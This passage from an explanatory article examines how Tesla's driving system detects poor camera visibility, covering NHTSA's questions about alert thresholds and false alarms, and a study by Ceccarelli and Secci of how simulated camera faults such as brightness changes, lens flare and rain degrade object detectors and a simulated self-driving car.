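In its July letter, NHTSA asked how the system detects poor visibility, giving confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples, and what confidence threshold triggers each alert. It also named two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requested the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and counts of correct and false alarms. These requests suggest that Tesla trained at least part of the detector on labelled examples. If so, the detector could, like other trained failure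 predictors, do worse on kinds of poor visibility that were rare in its training data.

The counts would be more informative than the crashes because they would show how many missed cases Tesla accepted in exchange for fewer false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor for the cameras in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. With about five in six alarms false, drivers may start to ignore them. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would also miss more minutes of poor visibility.

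Tesla appears to have faced this problem. NHTSA asked about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility, and about any trade-offs Tesla had observed. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Making the alert less noticeable makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may take longer to notice a correct warning. That delay would add to the reaction time in the stopping-distance formula even if the detector worked perfectly.

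### Simulated camera faults

Without waiting for crashes, researchers can measure how much visual damage a driving system tolerates. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed ways a car's camera can fail and applied 130 versions of these faults to street photographs from Karlsruhe. They then measured the average precision of six object detectors at finding cars. The detectors are now old, so the comparison between faults is more useful than the exact scores.

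The brightness tests used ten settings, from a factor of 0, which makes the image black, to 15, which makes it almost white. Only three settings darken the image, and at a factor of 15 every grey value of 17 or more turns white. Large changes in either direction drastically reduced average precision for all six detectors. Two of the detectors use a pair of cameras, and they did badly even though only one camera's images were changed.

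Ceccarelli and Secci point out that software can easily detect an entirely black or white image, although it can't easily recover the original. Mean brightness would therefore be a sensible way to detect a broken shutter, though it detects fog poorly.

Some faults that affect only part of the frame also greatly reduced detection performance. Lens flare, which adds a line of bright spots, lowered average precision from 89% to 57% for the most affected single-camera detector and from 87% to 60% for the least affected. The two-camera detectors lost at most 13 points, probably because the second camera still had a clear view. The effect of rain on the lens depended on the pattern of drops. Across five patterns, one detector's average precision ranged from 21% to 87%, compared with 88% on clean images. The type of fault is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms detection, and a degradation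 detector would need to determine whether the drops cover anything important.

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested 17 of the faults in a driving simulator, where a trained program drove a car using a single front camera. The car made 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each fault. It had four collisions on the clean trips, all on the longer routes with several turns. Black images were among the most harmful faults, but some trips on straight roads still succeeded because the car kept going straight and nothing was in its way. Real cars can also avoid a crash by chance, so crash reports alone can't show how often a degradation detector fails to detect that the cameras no longer show the road.
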